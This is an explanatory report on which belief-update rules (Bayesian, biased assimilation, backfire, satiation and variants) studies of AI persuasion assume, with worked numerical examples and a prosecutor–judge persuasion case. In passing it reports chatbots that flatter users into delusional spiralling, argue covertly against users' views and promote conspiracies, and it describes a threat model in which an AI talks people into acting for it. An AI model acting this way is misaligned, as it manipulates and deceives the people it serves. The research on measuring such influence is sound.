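# Which psychological models of belief updating AI influence studies should assume

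## What is a belief-update rule, and where do AI influence studies rely on one?

A belief-update rule is a function that takes a person's current belief and a message and returns the new belief. Psychologists, economists and political scientists use such rules to describe how people respond to evidence and argument, but they disagree about which rule describes people best. Chatbots now argue with people about immigration, vaccines and conspiracy theories, and recommender systems (software that picks the next video, song or news story for a user) choose much of what people see. Forecasting how these systems will affect public opinion requires some assumption about how beliefs change after one message and after many. Some researchers write this assumption as an equation, while others leave it unstated and readers have to infer it from their conclusions.

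### Belief, attitude and preference

To believe something is to regard it as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a belief in this sense need not involve active reflection or doubt. People believe, for example, that they have heads. Unlike a desire, a belief can turn out to be false. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and believes, perhaps falsely, that there is some inside.

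In this report, an attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a person, a policy or a product, as in survey research. Philosophers use the word more broadly and call belief an attitude too. A preference is a ranking of options. Someone who thinks a tax cut will raise investment has a belief, someone who supports the tax cut has an attitude, and someone who would rather have the tax cut than a new hospital has a preference.

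Studies of AI influence measure all of these, and researchers tend to call all the results persuasion. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) measured belief. In that study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for or against it, and average belief moved in the direction the chatbot argued. Political experiments more often measure attitudes. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared language models, the systems behind chatbots, with human persuaders. It sorted outcomes into attitude, intention and behaviour, with no separate category for belief. Ten of its twelve estimates are classed as attitude, but two of those ten are based on how effective participants thought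 a message was, not on whether it changed their minds.

People can correct a factual belief without changing a related opinion, so evidence about one outcome can mislead about the other. In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues asked whether people who read a fact-check of a candidate also revise their opinion of the candidate. The fact-checks made factual beliefs more accurate but barely changed opinions of the candidate.

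Effects on attitudes can also be a poor guide to effects on actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for real British petitions, then gave participants the chance to sign with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised both support and signing, but larger gains in support did not reliably come with more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 experimental conditions in one study and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in another. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of the eight strategies for winning signatures. These correlations are uncertain because they rest on so few data points, and the eight strategies differed little in the signatures they won, which makes any relationship with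 attitudes hard to detect. However, another result also suggests that persuasion affects attitudes and actions differently. Attitudes shifted mostly among people who did not yet support the cause, while signing rose mostly among people who already did.

Update rules are clearest when applied to beliefs, because evidence can bear on whether a belief is true. Applying them to attitudes requires first interpreting the attitude as a degree of belief. A participant who rates her agreement with "Social media are making people stupid" at 70 out of 100 is not estimating a 0.7 probability that the statement is true. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) use that statement in the experiments for *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. They treat such ratings as degrees of belief and acknowledge that most of their statements have no correct answer.

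### Prior, posterior and likelihood ratio

Suppose a woman has no idea whether vaccines are safe and puts the chance that they are at 0.5. This probability is her prior, meaning her belief before the message. Odds express the same belief as the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so her prior odds are 0.5 / 0.5, or 1.

She then reads a reassuring headline. If vaccines are safe, such a headline appears with probability 3/5; if they are not, with probability 2/5. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the message is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 1.5. To get her posterior odds, the odds after the message, she multiplies:

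prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1 × 1.5 = 1.5

Odds of 1.5 correspond to a probability of 1.5/2.5, so her posterior is 0.6. (The numbers are those of Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, who simulate a chatbot that passes such facts to a user.)

A reader who starts at 0.9 has prior odds of 9. The same headline raises those odds to 13.5, a probability of about 0.93, so it moves this confident reader by about three points and the undecided woman by ten. The likelihood ratio depends on where the message comes from. If the woman thinks her chatbot would have shown her a reassuring headline whatever the truth, the headline is equally probable either way, so the ratio is 1 and she has no reason to change her belief.

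Multiplying the odds in this way is Bayesian updating, one of four families of rules that recur in work on influence. Under biased assimilation, a person gives more weight to messages that agree with her present view than to messages that oppose it. Under backfire, she moves away from the position a message argues for, and her original view grows stronger. Under satiation, each further message on the same point affects her less than the one before.

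### The usual experiment

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure people's views, expose them to a message or a conversation, measure their views again, and compare the results with a control group. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this design in 18,978 conversations across four experiments. In the three that dealt with policy, each participant rated a stance on British politics on three scales from 0 to 100, which the researchers averaged. Software then randomly assigned the participant to a human persuader, an AI persuader or the control group. The persuasive conversations had a median length of 14 minutes. The control group also chatted with an AI, but about a neutral topic. Everyone then rated the stance again.

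Without the control group, researchers couldn't separate the effect of persuasion from the other effects of taking part in the study. People may answer differently the second time because they have thought about the question, or because a pleasant chat has put them in an agreeable mood. If agreement rises from 48 to 62 in the persuasion group and from 48 to 50 in the control group, the effect of the persuasion is 12 points (62 minus 50), not 14.

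Researchers report this difference in percentage points, meaning the difference between two percentages or between two positions on a hundred-point scale. A rise from 50 to 62 is 12 percentage points, but 24 percent. A point measures different things in different studies. In the policy experiments just described, it is one step on an agreement scale. In the petition experiments, it is one more person in every hundred who signs, and the conversations added 12.8 points in one study and 19.7 in the other. Where the outcome is a gift to charity out of a £1 bonus, a point is a penny. A 20-point rise in signatures therefore does not show more persuasion than a 13-point shift in agreement.

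The result is also an average, and many different patterns of individual change can produce the same average. Moore and colleagues asked participants for a rating at the beginning, after every chatbot message, and at the end. They sorted 84 of these series of ratings into two clusters. The 44 people in one cluster finished about 4 points from where they started. The 40 in the other finished about 44 points closer to the chatbot's position, after a large early jump and a partial drift back. The average over all 84 is roughly 23 points, which fits neither cluster. It is less clear whether the clusters represent two real types of people, because the clustering method returns as many groups as a researcher requests, and Moore and colleagues say the clusters mostly reflect how far people moved overall. Still, a before-and-after average could not have shown the early jump or the drift back.

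### Where a rule enters

Researchers can report how much participants' beliefs changed on average after one conversation without assuming an update rule. They need a rule if they use that average to predict the effect of many conversations, or of one conversation on other people. They also rely on update rules when they replace people with programs, describe users in equations, or argue about who could do harm with AI.

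To predict the effect of months of AI use from a study of one conversation, a forecaster must assume how the effects of repeated conversations combine. In the part of their sample that they could survey again, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI persuaders had moved agreement by 12.9 points straight after the conversation. These effects can't keep adding up, because ten such conversations would move agreement by 129 points on a 100-point scale. Each further conversation may add less, or the gains may decay between conversations. Decay is the loss of an achieved belief change over time after exposure ends. There is good evidence that some decay happens. The same people showed an effect of 1.9 points five to ten months later, and *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the initial effect remained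 after one month. Neither follow-up shows how much a second or a tenth conversation would add.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested longer exposure directly. Of 3,160 participants, some used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. This is a strong reason not to estimate the effect of longer exposure by multiplying the effect of one session. The result does not identify a particular update rule, because the covert chatbot argued only when the subject came up, so its users may have seen few arguments.

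Applying an average effect to a different audience also requires a belief-update rule. In the 2025 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, the average condition moved participants by 9.4 points, but it moved those who had disagreed at the start by 15.2. The first figure would be wrong for a campaign that faces mostly opponents, and both would be wrong for one that faces mostly supporters. Anyone who applies 9.4 points to a new population regardless of its mix of views is implicitly using a rule in which everyone moves the same distance, whatever their starting view.

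**Simulated targets.** Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a simulated target, a program that stands in for a human in persuasion tests or training. Every such target has an update rule. When a researcher asks a language model to play a person, the rule is whatever the model's training produced, and nobody has written it down. Moore and colleagues tested five language models and a script that only repeated its claim as persuaders against three different simulated targets, and the ranking of the persuaders changed with the target.

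Mathematical models of recommenders and chatbots state their belief-update rules explicitly. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) analyse a recommender that treats users' tastes as fixed, although each recommendation draws those tastes towards the recommended item. They find that a recommender that mostly repeats what has worked so far can polarise its users. They also describe two models that use other rules. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, users agree more with recommendations that match their present view and reject those that do not, which is biased assimilation. In Kleinberg and Immorlica's, the reward from an item grows with the time since it last appeared, which resembles satiation. Chandra and colleagues simulate a user who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule while talking to a chatbot that tends to validate whatever she has just said.

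These conclusions are calculated or simulated from the rule, so they apply to real users only as far as the rule describes how those users update their beliefs. But modellers can choose a rule for reasons other than realism. Chandra and colleagues rightly use an idealised rule because they want to know whether even a perfect reasoner would be at risk, not because they think people are perfect Bayesians.

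A **threat model** is an account of who could cause harm with AI influence, by what route, and to whom. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes two common ones. Persuasive AI could threaten elections, and an AI system that cannot yet act in the world on its own could talk people into acting for it. These threat models rely on different belief-update rules. To sway an election, a chatbot would have to shift a great many people's beliefs modestly, and the shifts would have to last until polling day. To talk one employee into a dangerous act, it would have to shift that person's beliefs a lot, perhaps over weeks of contact, and the average effect of a 14-minute chat about policy is little evidence of whether it could.

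In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) combined two survey experiments with a simulation exercise to compare the cost of persuading large numbers of voters by chatbot with the cost of ordinary campaigning. Following the political scientist John Zaller, they separate persuasion into two steps, since a voter has to receive a message before she can accept it. An update rule covers only the second step. If voters will not sit through a political conversation with a chatbot, the effect on an election will be small whichever rule they follow. Tadepalli observes that AI beats expert persuaders in experiments but has left no sign of comparable influence outside them. This counts against simple extrapolation from the experiments, but it cannot show which rule people follow once they do listen.

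## How do the four rules work, and what does each predict from the same messages?

Each of the four families has several formulas, and researchers do not use the names consistently. For example, some models called "biased assimilation" also produce backfire. The formulas are easiest to compare by the weight they give a message's likelihood ratio, which can be full, reduced, shrinking or negative.

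### Bayesian updating and its distortions

In symbols, Bayesian updating is

O₁ = O₀ × L

where O₀ is the prior odds, L the likelihood ratio of the message and O₁ the posterior odds. A second message multiplies the odds again. Two messages with a ratio of 1.5 multiply them by 2.25, in whichever order they come, provided the second is fresh evidence and does not just repeat the first.

In 1980 the economist David Grether added two exponents (the caret marks a power):

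O₁ = O₀^α × L^β

The exponent α sets how much weight the person gives her prior, which is what she believed before the message. If α is below 1, she gives her prior too little weight, which economists call base-rate neglect. If it is above 1, she gives her prior too much weight. The exponent β sets how much she infers from the message, which is too little if β is below 1 and too much if it is above 1. When both exponents equal 1, the rule is Bayes' rule.

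Under base-rate neglect, a message can lower a person's belief in a claim even when it is uninformative or supports the claim. Suppose a man believes a claim with probability 0.8, so his odds are 4, and α is 0.5 and β is 1. A message that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false (L = 1) reduces his odds to the square root of 4, or 2, and his belief to 0.67. A message that supports the claim with a ratio of 1.5 leaves him with odds of 3 and a belief of 0.75, which is still lower than where he started.

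A persuader can exploit this drift. Kobayashi (2026), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, considers a prosecutor facing a judge who initially puts the probability of guilt below 0.5. If the judge's α is below 1, the prosecutor does better by presenting evidence in two steps than in one, because the judge's belief drifts towards 0.5 even when the first step contains no information. More generally, Grether's rule gives the same posterior for messages received together and one at a time only if α is 1.

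Whether two messages move a person further together or apart depends on where she starts. With α at 0.5, two messages, each with a ratio of 1.5, take an undecided person to 0.69 if they arrive together and 0.65 if they arrive separately. Separate messages move her less because the first has become part of her prior by the time the second arrives, so she discounts it. Someone who starts at 0.2 moves further when the messages arrive separately (0.57 against 0.53), because she discounts her own opposing prior twice. The same arguments could therefore have different effects depending on whether a chatbot spreads them over a conversation or puts them all in one reply.

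Another way to bend Bayes' rule is to mix its answer with some other belief. This is affine distortion:

new belief = χ × reference belief + (1 − χ) × Bayesian posterior

Here χ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how far the person departs from Bayes. If the reference belief is her own prior, she moves in the right direction but not far enough. When χ is 0.5, an undecided woman who should go to 0.60 goes only to 0.55. If the reference belief is something else, such as the line her party takes, the rule pulls her towards that line whatever the message was. In a variant called motivated updating, the person picks χ to balance the disadvantage of departing from Bayes against the comfort of staying near a belief she favours.

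The weight can also depend on the message. In *Conservative Updating* (2021), an agent puts more weight on her prior after a message that conflicts with it than after one that agrees, and the affine rule then reproduces confirmation bias. So the families overlap, and people found to update too little on average may be updating far too little on unwelcome news and correctly on the rest.

Researchers can also build these formulas into a simulated target. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) told language models to act as a court that updates by Bayes' rule, Grether's rule, affine distortion or motivated updating, and showed them evidence from historical London trials in three rounds. Large models could approximate the equations from instructions alone, while small ones needed extra training. The rule for such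 a target is explicit, but it may not be the rule people use.

All of these formulas treat a belief as a single number. Moore and colleagues' simulated target instead has a small network of linked beliefs, with an average of 3.45 supporting beliefs for each topic. If a persuader raises its belief that short videos reduce attention spans, its belief that social media make people stupid rises too. A language model splits each message into claims. The program then weights each claim by its relevance and by how strongly the target responds to logic, emotion or authority, and adjusts the linked probabilities. The target is a Bayesian network, but it departs from ideal Bayesian updating because the same evidence changes its beliefs more when the message uses the kind of appeal it responds to.

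### Biased assimilation

The best-known formula for biased assimilation grew out of a model in which people repeatedly average their own opinion with the opinions around them. Averaging of this kind can only bring people closer together. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, wanted a rule that could also drive them apart. For one person in a fixed environment, such as a stable set of news sources, it is

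new x = (w × x + x^b × s) / (w + x^b × s + (1 − x)^b × (1 − s))

The person's opinion, x, is her degree of support for a position, from 0 to 1. The average opinion in her environment is s, and w is the weight she gives her own opinion. The bias parameter, b, is zero or more. She multiplies the support she meets, s, by x^b, and the opposition she meets, 1 − s, by (1 − x)^b, so when b is above zero, a strong supporter gives support more weight than opposition. When b is zero, both factors are 1 and she averages her own opinion with s.

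Suppose two people start at 0.2 and 0.8, w is 1, and the environment is evenly split, with s at 0.5. If they are unbiased, they move to 0.35 and 0.65. If b is 2, they move to 0.16 and 0.84, so the same inconclusive evidence makes each of them more extreme. The formula was designed to reproduce this pattern, which Charles Lord and colleagues reported in a 1979 experiment.

The model has a tipping point whenever b is above 1. With b at 2 and an environment that leans slightly in favour (s = 0.6), the tipping point is 0.4. Anyone who starts above it ends at 1, and anyone who starts below it ends at 0. A woman at 0.2 therefore moves away from a source whose average view is 0.6. An observer could easily mistake this for backfire, but she moves away because the source also supplies a good deal of opposing evidence, which she accepts almost at face value. If the source were wholly one-sided (s =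 1), she would move towards it, but only from 0.2 to 0.23, whereas an unbiased averager would move to 0.6. Biased assimilation therefore looks like stubbornness when the evidence is one-sided and like polarisation when it is mixed.

With any b above zero, the formula also never moves a person at either end of the scale. Someone at exactly 0 stays there whatever she hears, even if the source's view is very close to her own. Bayes' rule has the same effect, since no likelihood ratio can raise odds of zero. "Bounded confidence" models instead assume that people ignore any opinion too far from their own, whereas biased assimilation still gives a distant opinion a little weight. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of mathematical models of opinion, treats the two as separate.

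### Backfire under its own name and under another

To get backfire, the weight has to turn negative. Chen, Tsaparas and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion Dynamics with Backfire Effect and Biased Assimilation*, do this for people in a social network. Their rule for one person and one source is

weight = 1 + k × y × p

new y = (w × y + weight × p) / (w + weight)

Opinions now run from −1 to 1. The person's opinion is y, the source's is p, and w is again the weight she gives her own view. The parameter k measures her entrenchment (Chen and colleagues write it as β, which is unrelated to Grether's β). If y and p have the same sign, their product is positive and she gives the source extra weight. If they disagree mildly, she gives it less weight than normal, which is biased assimilation. If they disagree so strongly that k × y × p falls below −1, the weight is negative and her opinion moves away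 from the source's.

Suppose a woman's opinion is −0.6, the source's is 0.8, and w is 1. If k is 1, the weight is 0.52 and she moves most of the way to neutral, to −0.12. If k is 2.5, the weight is −0.2 and she moves away from the source, to −0.95. At that higher entrenchment, people whose opinions start below −0.5 end up at −1, the lowest value the model allows on its scale of −1 to 1, while milder opponents eventually adopt the source's view. The model therefore predicts backfire among strong opponents, and a study would have to look at them separately to find it.

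A third rule comes from work on advertising and recommenders. Hązła, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization*, introduced it for campaigns that reach everyone, and Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, applied it to recommendations chosen for one user:

new u = u + η × ⟨u, v⟩ × v, rescaled to length 1

The user's preferences are a list of numbers, u, with one entry per topic, and v is a matching list that describes the item. The step size η is a positive number that sets how strongly one item affects her. The inner product ⟨u, v⟩ is the sum of each entry of u times the matching entry of v. It is positive when she likes the item and negative when she dislikes it. The rescaling keeps the length of u as a vector fixed, so only the balance between topics changes.

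Suppose there are two topics, politics and sport, and a user is at −0.6 on politics and 0.8 on sport. The recommender shows her a purely political video, (1, 0), so the inner product is −0.6. With η at 1, she moves to (−1.2, 0.8), which rescales to about (−0.83, 0.55), so she dislikes politics more than before. After three such videos, she is at −0.99 on politics. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the inner product never changes sign when the recommender keeps showing the same item, so a user who starts out disliking it ends at its exact opposite.

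Dean and Morgenstern and Hązła and colleagues call this biased assimilation. The label fits how a user responds to items she likes, but her response to items she dislikes is backfire, since she moves away from the item and her original view grows stronger. Alidou, Baligács and Hązła (2025), in *Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension*, still use the name for both effects, describing biased assimilation as bringing opinions together when they are positively correlated and pushing them apart when they are negatively correlated.

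The repulsion is also very strong. *Inevitability of Polarization in Geometric Opinion Exchange* (2024) notes that an opinion in this model attracts people exactly as much as its opposite repels them. An advertisement for a policy therefore has the same effect on any given person as an advertisement against it. Hązła and colleagues concede that this may look like "a cynical assumption about human nature", and that it makes it impossible to persuade an opponent directly. They reply that real persuaders work indirectly, by tying their cause to something the audience already likes. This describes much advertising fairly, but it fits badly with the chatbot experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, in which direct argument moved people who initially disagreed even more than it moved the average participant.

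### Satiation, mere exposure and hedonic adaptation

Satiation needs a weight that shrinks as messages accumulate. One simple version is

Oₙ = Oₙ₋₁ × L^(r^(n − 1))

Here n counts the messages on the same point, Oₙ is the odds after the nth message, and r is a number between 0 and 1. If r is one half, the first message has full weight, the second a half, the third a quarter, and so on. These weights never add up to more than 2, so a campaign of any length can do no more than two full-weight messages would. An undecided person who hears messages with a ratio of 1.5 never gets past a probability of 0.69.

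Other shrinking weights have no such ceiling. In one version of their model, Dean and Morgenstern divide the step size by the number of recommendations so far (plus a constant), so that users become less sensitive over time. If the weights in the odds formula shrink in the same way, as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, ten messages have the combined weight of about 2.9 full-weight messages, and a hundred have that of about 5.2. The undecided person's belief reaches 0.77 after ten messages and 0.89 after a hundred, and it keeps rising. Both formulas give diminishing returns and look much alike over a short experiment, but forecasting the effect of a year of contact requires knowing which is closer to the truth.

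Repetition can also make people like something more. Psychologists call this the mere-exposure effect, and they distinguish it from hedonic adaptation, the tendency of satisfaction to return to a baseline after a time. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, turn both into rules for the users of a recommender:

mere exposure: new π = π + γ × (v − π)

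hedonic adaptation: new π = π + γ × (π₀ − π)

The user's current preference is π, her baseline preference is π₀, the item she sees is v, and γ is the fraction of the remaining distance that her preference moves in one step. Under mere exposure, her preference moves towards whatever she sees, whether or not she liked it. Under hedonic adaptation, it moves towards her baseline regardless of what she sees.

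In this example, a user's liking for sport is −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, γ is 0.1, and a recommender keeps showing her sport videos, which have a value of 1. Mere exposure raises her liking to −0.35 after one video and 0.48 after ten. Hedonic adaptation alone leaves it at −0.5 if that is her baseline. If something else had already raised it to 0.48, ten steps of adaptation would bring it back down to −0.16. The inner-product rule would lower her liking from −0.5 towards −1.

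Mere exposure also has diminishing returns, because each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance. Unlike in satiation with a ceiling, the user ends up liking the item fully, however much she disliked it at first. Hedonic adaptation is closer to decay, since it undoes a change that has already happened. A pull back like this would help to explain why some people in Moore and colleagues' experiment jumped early and then drifted part of the way back. Bayesian updating, biased assimilation, backfire and satiation cannot produce that drift from a steady stream of messages on one side, because under each of them a person who has started moving one way keeps going that way or slows down.

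Curmei and colleagues also model operant conditioning, in which people repeat what has rewarded them. A video that is better than the user has come to expect shifts her preferences towards it, and a disappointing one shifts them away. In simulations this makes preferences swing back and forth. They found no evidence of this pattern in the psychological literature, so they suggest testing the formula on a real recommender or changing it. More broadly, they advise naming the psychological effect first, then writing the formula, and then checking whether its predictions are believable. They fault an earlier model on this last point because repeated recommendations make a user's interest in an item grow without limit.

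The researchers who proposed these formulas did not fit them to data. The formulas also leave out a good deal, such as whether a user scrolled past a video or watched it to the end. They describe liking rather than belief, and someone can grow fond of a slogan from hearing it often and still think it false. A modeller who uses the mere exposure formula to study beliefs therefore assumes that repetition persuades or, with the satiation formula, that it soon stops persuading.

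### Three people and ten messages

Suppose three people start with beliefs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in a claim and receive ten messages in favour of it, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Each message multiplies a person's odds by 1.5 raised to a weight. The weight is always 1 under Bayes. While a person's belief is below 0.5, the weight is a quarter under biased assimilation and minus a quarter under backfire; otherwise it is 1 under both. Under satiation, the weight starts at 1 for everyone and halves with each message.

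The person at 0.2 starts with odds of 0.25. Under Bayes and satiation, the first message raises her odds to 0.375, which is a belief of 0.27. With a weight of a quarter, the message multiplies her starting odds by only 1.107, and her belief rises to 0.22. With a weight of minus a quarter, it divides her starting odds by 1.107, and her belief falls to 0.18. The other two people move to 0.60 and 0.86 under every rule.

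In the table, the gap is the difference between the beliefs of the people who started at 0.2 and 0.8. The gap starts at 0.60 and the mean starts at 0.50.

| Rule | Mean after 1 message | Gap after 1 | The three people after 10 messages | Mean after 10 | Gap after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.94, 0.98, >0.99 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Biased assimilation | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.41, 0.98, >0.99 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
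| Backfire | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.08, 0.98, >0.99 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Satiation | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.36, 0.69, 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

A study that shows each participant only one message cannot distinguish Bayes from satiation, however large its sample, because both rules predict the same posterior for each person after the first message. After ten messages, Bayes predicts near-unanimous agreement, while satiation predicts a modest shift.

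After one message, the means under biased assimilation and backfire are only two or three points from the Bayesian mean, a difference that a small experiment could easily miss. The rules differ much more clearly among people who start out opposed, who gain seven points under Bayes, gain two under biased assimilation and lose two under backfire. Researchers can therefore learn something about these rules from a single message if they report results by starting view.

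After ten messages, the means are far apart for most pairs of rules, but those for backfire (0.69) and satiation (0.65) remain close, even though the two rules affect the group differently. Backfire has split it into two near-certain supporters and one near-certain opponent, while satiation has moved everyone a little and left them about as far apart as before.

The results also depend on stopping at ten messages. Under biased assimilation, the opponent's belief keeps rising slowly and passes 0.5 at the fourteenth message. She then gives each message full weight and reaches 0.92 by the twentieth. Under backfire, she is at 0.03 after twenty messages. If all the messages point the same way, this version of biased assimilation only delays agreement.

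Mixed messages change that. Suppose five of the ten messages favour the claim and alternate with five that oppose it equally strongly. A Bayesian ends with the belief she started with. Under biased assimilation, if people above 0.5 discount opposing messages in the same way, the person at 0.2 falls to 0.05 and the person at 0.8 rises to 0.95. The gap between them grows from 0.60 to 0.90, although the evidence favours neither side overall. A single persuasive chatbot may never send mixed messages, but people who get their news from many sources see arguments on both sides.

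Under Grether's rule with α at 0.5 and β at 1, an undecided person's belief follows the same path as under satiation, reaching 0.60 after one message, 0.65 after two and 0.69 after ten. It levels off under Grether's rule because she forgets half of what she has learned, measured in log-odds, with each new message, whereas under satiation the messages lose their force. The two rules differ for people who start at 0.2 and 0.8. Under Grether's rule they also end at 0.69, and the gap between them closes almost completely, while under satiation it stays at 0.54. A levelling-off among undecided participants is therefore weak evidence for satiation.

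The weights of a quarter and a half are arbitrary, and the size of every difference between the rules' predictions depends on them. If people gave opposing messages nine tenths of their proper weight, biased assimilation would be very hard to tell from Bayes. Bayes and satiation predict the same first step whatever the weights, because satiation by definition discounts a point only after someone has already heard it once.

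### When ten messages are really one

The Bayesian figure of 0.97 depends on each message being fresh evidence. Suppose instead that all ten are headlines based on a single press release, and that everyone knows it. After the first headline, the other nine will appear whether or not the claim is true, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and a Bayesian updates only on the first. The three people end at 0.27, 0.60 and 0.86, with a mean of 0.58 and a gap of 0.58, the same as after one message.

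Most real cases fall between fully independent messages and pure copies. In the earlier example, a reassuring headline appears with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are not. Suppose that each later headline has an even chance of copying the one before. After one reassuring headline, the next is reassuring with probability 0.8 if vaccines are safe (one half for a copy, plus half of 3/5) and 0.7 if they are not, so its likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14. After ten reassuring headlines, a Bayesian who began undecided gives a probability of 0.83 that vaccines are safe, compared with 0.98 if all the headlines were independent and 0.60 if all the later ones were copies.

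A perfect Bayesian can therefore show diminishing returns. She looks satiated from the outside, but she has a good reason to give later messages less weight, and she would give full weight to an eleventh message on the same point if it came from a new and independent source. Under the halving rule, that message would get 1/1024 of full weight, because the weight depends only on how many earlier messages made the same point, whatever their source.

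People can also make the opposite mistake and treat copies as fresh evidence, which economists call correlation neglect. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a review of how people learn from one another, describes it as a type of double-counting in which people treat what they hear from several others as independent although it has a common source. Someone who does this with the ten headlines reaches the Bayesian figures in the table, with a mean of 0.97, when the evidence justifies only 0.58.

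Poor memory for sources is one possible cause. *Influence of Repetition through Limited Recall* (2022) models people reading a feed in which several senders repeat themselves. Messages from other senders make a reader more likely to forget that she has already heard from a particular sender, and when she forgets, she double counts that sender's message. If this is right, the same ten repetitions should have a larger effect in a crowded feed than in a conversation with a single chatbot, where the source is obvious.

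The problem remains even when the source is obvious, because an AI's answer can overlap with what the user already knows. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a decision-maker combines her own information with an AI's as if the two were independent. When they overlap, she takes their agreement as confirmation and counts the shared part twice. A similar error can occur when a chatbot picks examples to fit the user's theory. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), each example raises the user's confidence if she takes it as new evidence, even though it gives her no new information about the world.

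Unlike the errors in the table, correlation neglect is a mistake about how messages relate to one another. As *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) notes, a person who has it is a standard Bayesian when she receives only one message, so no experiment with a single message can detect it. The same paper cites a 2022 result by Levy and colleagues that a sender who can send many messages and choose how they are correlated can lead such a person to hold almost any belief.

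## How much do conclusions about AI change when the assumed rule changes?

Changing the assumed update rule can shift a forecast by a few points or reverse it. The clearest examples come from theories of strategic persuasion, models of recommenders and tests on simulated targets, where a researcher can swap one rule for another and hold everything else fixed. These comparisons show which conclusions depend on getting the rule right, though not which rule real people follow.

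### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) sets out the standard theory of strategic persuasion. The persuader can choose how to investigate but cannot lie about what the investigation finds. In the paper's main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction in every case, while a judge wants to reach the right verdict. The judge knows how the prosecutor investigates.

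Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt seems at least as likely as innocence. She would acquit everyone if she had no evidence, and convict 30% if an investigation always revealed the truth.

The prosecutor gets more convictions from a less accurate investigation. Suppose it returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people then get a "guilty" report. That report raises a Bayesian judge's belief in guilt to 0.5, just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty. If any more innocent defendants got a "guilty" report, the report would leave her belief below 0.5 and she would acquit everyone.

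Now suppose that the judge is slow to change her mind, and that her new belief is one quarter her prior and three quarters the Bayesian posterior. A "guilty" report has to be more convincing to bring her to 0.5. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, give a formula for this case:

cutoff = prior + (threshold − prior) / weight on the Bayesian posterior

conviction rate = prior / cutoff

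The cutoff is the Bayesian posterior that the report must produce for the judge to convict, which here is 0.3 + 0.2/0.75, or about 0.57. The conviction rate is then 0.3/0.57, or 53%. If the judge gave the Bayesian posterior a weight below about 0.29, even conclusive proof of guilt would not persuade her to convict.

A judge who underweights her prior is easier to persuade. Her prior odds of guilt are 3/7, or 0.43, but under Grether's rule with α at 0.5 she uses their square root, 0.65. A likelihood ratio of 1.53 then brings her to even odds, whereas a Bayesian needs 2.33. The investigation can therefore accuse 65% of innocent defendants, and she convicts 76% of all defendants.

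The same calculation applies to judges who resist evidence of guilt because it contradicts their current view. The table assumes that the prosecutor knows the judge's rule and designs the best investigation for it.

| How the judge updates | Likelihood ratio needed | Innocent defendants convicted | All defendants convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 2.3 | 43% | 60% | 70% |
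| Keeps a quarter weight on her prior | 3.1 | 33% | 53% | 77% |
| Underweights her prior (α = 0.5) | 1.5 | 65% | 76% | 54% |
| Biased assimilation (evidence of guilt gets a quarter of its proper weight) | 29.6 | 3% | 32% | 98% |
| Backfire (evidence of guilt lowers her belief in guilt) | none is enough | 0% | 0% | 70% |

Surprisingly, the judge with biased assimilation is almost always right (last column). She demands nearly conclusive proof, and this prosecutor can supply it, so he has to run a nearly honest investigation to get any convictions. If he could produce only weak evidence, she would acquit everyone.

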